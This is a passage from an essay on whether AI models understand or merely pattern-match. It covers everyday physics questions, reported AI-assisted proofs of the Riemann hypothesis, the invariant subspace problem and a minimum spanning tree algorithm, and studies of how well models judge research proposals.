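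The everyday questions also differ from technical problem solving. People answered them quickly, without pencil or paper, and nobody had taught them a method. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that abstract models are most useful in well-defined domains, where people rely on formal training and written procedures. Mechanics is such a domain. The experts who sorted physics problems also recognised types of problem, but they could say when a method applied. So the finding that people match patterns when answering everyday questions does not make it acceptable for an engineer, or a model doing an engineer's work, to apply the wrong formula.

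The wagon question comes closest to physics. When Ali pushes on the wagon from inside, the wagon pushes back equally on Ali, so the two forces cancel for Ali and the wagon together. A hard shove might jolt the wagon slightly, but it can't set the two rolling. Three-quarters of respondents said the wagon would move. It would be useful to know how many physics students would say the same, and whether drawing the forces would change their minds.

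## Problems that had no known solution

Every question in the tests described so far has a known answer, including the wagon question and those set in invented worlds. No model can have memorised the solution to an open problem, and the programmers of Block's imaginary machine could not have put that solution on their list. In late 2026, AI models helped to solve several problems that had been open for decades. For three of them, the people involved have described, at least roughly, what the AI did and what they did themselves.

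### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one particular line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this function encodes the prime numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to a given size must be close to the usual estimate. Below a trillion, for example, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes, and the hypothesis limits the error to about 1.1 million.

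On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It came without a paper, as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), released the next day, the people who maintain Lean's shared library of mathematics certified that the proof was correct. Several independent programs had verified every step. These checks don't show that the code proves the intended theorem, so the communities also compared its final statement with a version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted.

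*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude worked. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had succeeded in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a richer setting that resembled the simplified one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the hypothesis that uses polynomials in place of whole numbers and that mathematicians had long since proved. Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so the equation has at most 1,000 solutions. If the zero at each solution is repeated ten times, as it is for (x − 3)¹⁰ at x = 3, the equation has at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians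 call this repetition multiplicity and detect it by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, which made the method hard to apply to the primes.

Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain partly replaces multiplicity. Claude proposed the length of the chain, which is √X for a weighted count of the primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge picked this as the suggestion most likely to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline begins on 6 October with a related result that OpenAI had announced, and ends on 16 November. The proof combined an old method with a tool from another branch of mathematics, with help from a result a few weeks old.

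Anthropic had reported in August that Claude could not prove the hypothesis, though the attempt led to a new result about the zeta function. The later success might be due to a stronger model, OpenAI's result or Alpöge's guidance, but his account doesn't show which of these mattered.

### The invariant subspace problem

An operator turns each point of a space into another point in a way that respects addition and scaling. The shift, for example, acts on endless lists of numbers and turns (a, b, c, …) into (0, a, b, c, …). The lists that begin with 0 form a smaller space inside the whole one, and the shift turns each of them into another list that begins with 0. Mathematicians call such a smaller space an invariant subspace.

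The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. A Hilbert space is a space with lengths and angles, such as the space of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared absolute values have a finite sum. The subspace must be closed, meaning it contains its own limits, and can't be just the zero point or the whole space. On 2 December, Anthropic released a construction of an operator that has no such subspace.

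If an operator is applied repeatedly to any nonzero point, the linear combinations of the results, together with their limits, form a closed invariant subspace. For a counterexample, this subspace must be the whole space for every nonzero starting point. The shift fails this test because a list that begins with 0 can never lead to one that begins with 1.

*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes the operator as a stack of small shifting blocks coupled together. Anthropic credits the result to an internal Claude model and says its researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. The Lean version is 3,753 lines long. The auditors ran it through three proof-checking programs and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces and closed subspaces. If the subspaces did not have to be closed, the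 problem would have the opposite answer.

The model had some precedents. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles. Shifts are also commonly used to build operators. But the literature conflicted on Hilbert spaces. In 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper arguing that every operator on a Hilbert space does have an invariant subspace, so a model that repeated the latest claims would have got the answer wrong.

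### Minimum spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Suppose the possible links between four towns are A–B at a cost of 1, B–C at 2, A–C at 3, C–D at 4 and B–D at 5. A standard method goes through the links from cheapest to most expensive and skips any that would close a loop. It keeps A–B and B–C, skips A–C and keeps C–D, for a total cost of 7.

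Sorting a million links takes about 20 steps per link, and that number grows with the network. Computer scientists wanted a linear-time algorithm, one whose work per link stays fixed. In the 1990s they found one that relies on random choices, and they also learned to check a proposed minimum spanning tree in linear time. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted on 23 November, gives the first linear-time method for finding the tree without random choices.

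They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that month. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument. Researchers have little reason to understate their contribution, so this statement is more convincing than a company's praise for its own product.

### Recalling, recombining and understanding

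Recall of a finished solution cannot explain these results. The closest thing to one was a manuscript of more than 900 pages on the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. But it takes a different approach, and Masullo had shared it only with other mathematicians and says it is far from ready.

The models also did not run one stored procedure from start to finish, since none existed. They could still have used templates for the small steps, trying known methods in many combinations and using a checker to reject the failures. If a model has one chance in 10,000 of finding a valid proof on each attempt, the probability that at least one of 30,000 attempts works is about 95%, and Lean can identify it. Without a checker, someone would have to find the few valid proofs among the 30,000 attempts.

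The checker also does part of what conceptual understanding requires. A solver who can't tell when a method doesn't apply may still succeed if a program rejects every misuse of it, so the model and the checker together may have an ability that the model alone lacks.

Blind recombination would succeed far less often than once in 10,000 attempts. If a proof takes twenty steps and there are a hundred plausible moves at each, there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences. Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true but not that it leads towards the theorem, so the model needs some way to tell which moves are promising. The proofs alone don't show whether it does this through a grasp of the mathematics or a statistical sense of which techniques tend to go together.

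Recombination is also a large part of mathematicians' work. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's description of the proof fits the second, and few people would call the proof template matching if a person had found it.

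A list of successes can also mislead, because nobody announces the problems on which a model failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepts that AI might earlier have been solving famous problems that happened to suit it. He thinks this explanation fails for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. That is still only one problem, and a strong mathematician guided the work.

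### Judgement without a checker

No program can check whether a research project is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points above the other. The model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

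Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The 19 models that took the test scored between 41% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, but the test had only 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of about ten points either way. If all 19 models had guessed, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one reached 60%. Fable 5 probably did better than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and rose by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time.

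Some of the errors had an identifiable cause. Each proposal answered a motivating question, and the scoring guide told people and models not to focus on how well it did so, but the models did. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. This implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question, compared with nine expected from guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. How closely a proposal echoes the question is a surface feature, and it misled the models much as the hydrogen bonds did.

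Human preferences are a less reliable standard than a proof checker. Before they discussed the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and the 77% figure applies only to the pairs that survived the filtering. A model could disagree with these ten people and still have sound judgement. Still, newer models have not closed the gap. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind the spanning tree algorithm, scored below chance.

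Models have done much better in the same field when they could measure their progress. Anthropic had Claude train small models to do better on public benchmarks of failures such as deception and sycophancy, and Claude's best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The comparison is loose, because carrying out research is a different task from judging proposals.

*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger study, also found weak judgement. AI agents read a research area's literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with the papers people published in the same area in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions people later pursued than at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI rated the agents' ideas furthest behind people's on their chances of success. That comparison may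 make people's ideas look better than they are, because failed projects seldom become papers.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), writing as a user in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. Training probably explains part of the gap, since developers can let a model practise millions of times on tasks that a program can mark. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work on anything people can definitely test.

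The gap doesn't show that a model fails to understand mathematics, since number theorists might also do badly at ranking proposals about AI safety. A closer test would ask a model to choose between approaches to an open mathematical problem before anyone knew which would work. In one discouraging anecdote, Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Human forecasters also did poorly, having expected a proof in about 2035.

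### Explaining, shortening and reusing a proof

According to Hills, someone who understands why a theorem is true can explain the reason in their own words and apply it to a similar case. Producing a proof that Lean accepts doesn't require either ability.

The invariant subspace result is already easy to explain, at least to specialists. The paper is five pages long, according to the headline of Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026), and the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step account of the construction within days. This shows that people can follow the argument, but it is weaker evidence that Claude could explain it, because Anthropic's researchers had improved the paper's presentation.

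The Riemann proof is much harder to explain, and Alpöge released it before he had mastered all the surrounding mathematics. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, written with Claude and two other AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language, but proves none of them outright and relies on the Lean code for part of the argument. Because the guide was only two days' work, it is better evidence of the proof's difficulty than of the models' limits.

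Shortening the proof went faster. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of 300,000. Even the readable version is less than a fiftieth of the original length. Some of the reduction may have come from better ideas and some from deleting repetition, but the line counts don't show how much came from each. Similarly, a student can shorten a solution to Kortemeyer's elevator problem by tidying up the algebra, but learns something about elevators only by noticing that g cancels.

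There is a little evidence of reuse. The same method proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which track primes according to their remainders, such as primes that end in 1 or in 3. That is a similar case in Hills's sense, though it is close to the original. Mathematicians hope to use the ideas further afield, but Williams reports that the proof is still too long and too rough for anyone to say whether they can. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on finding the quickest routes through a network, already cites the spanning tree paper, though a citation doesn't show that it borrowed the idea. Its authors also had help from GPT-6.2 Astra.

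Mathematicians have a sharper test for proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that shares an important symmetry with the zeta function but has nontrivial zeros off that line. Any correct proof must therefore fail at some step when applied to their function, and a solver who understood the proof could identify that step and explain why it fails.
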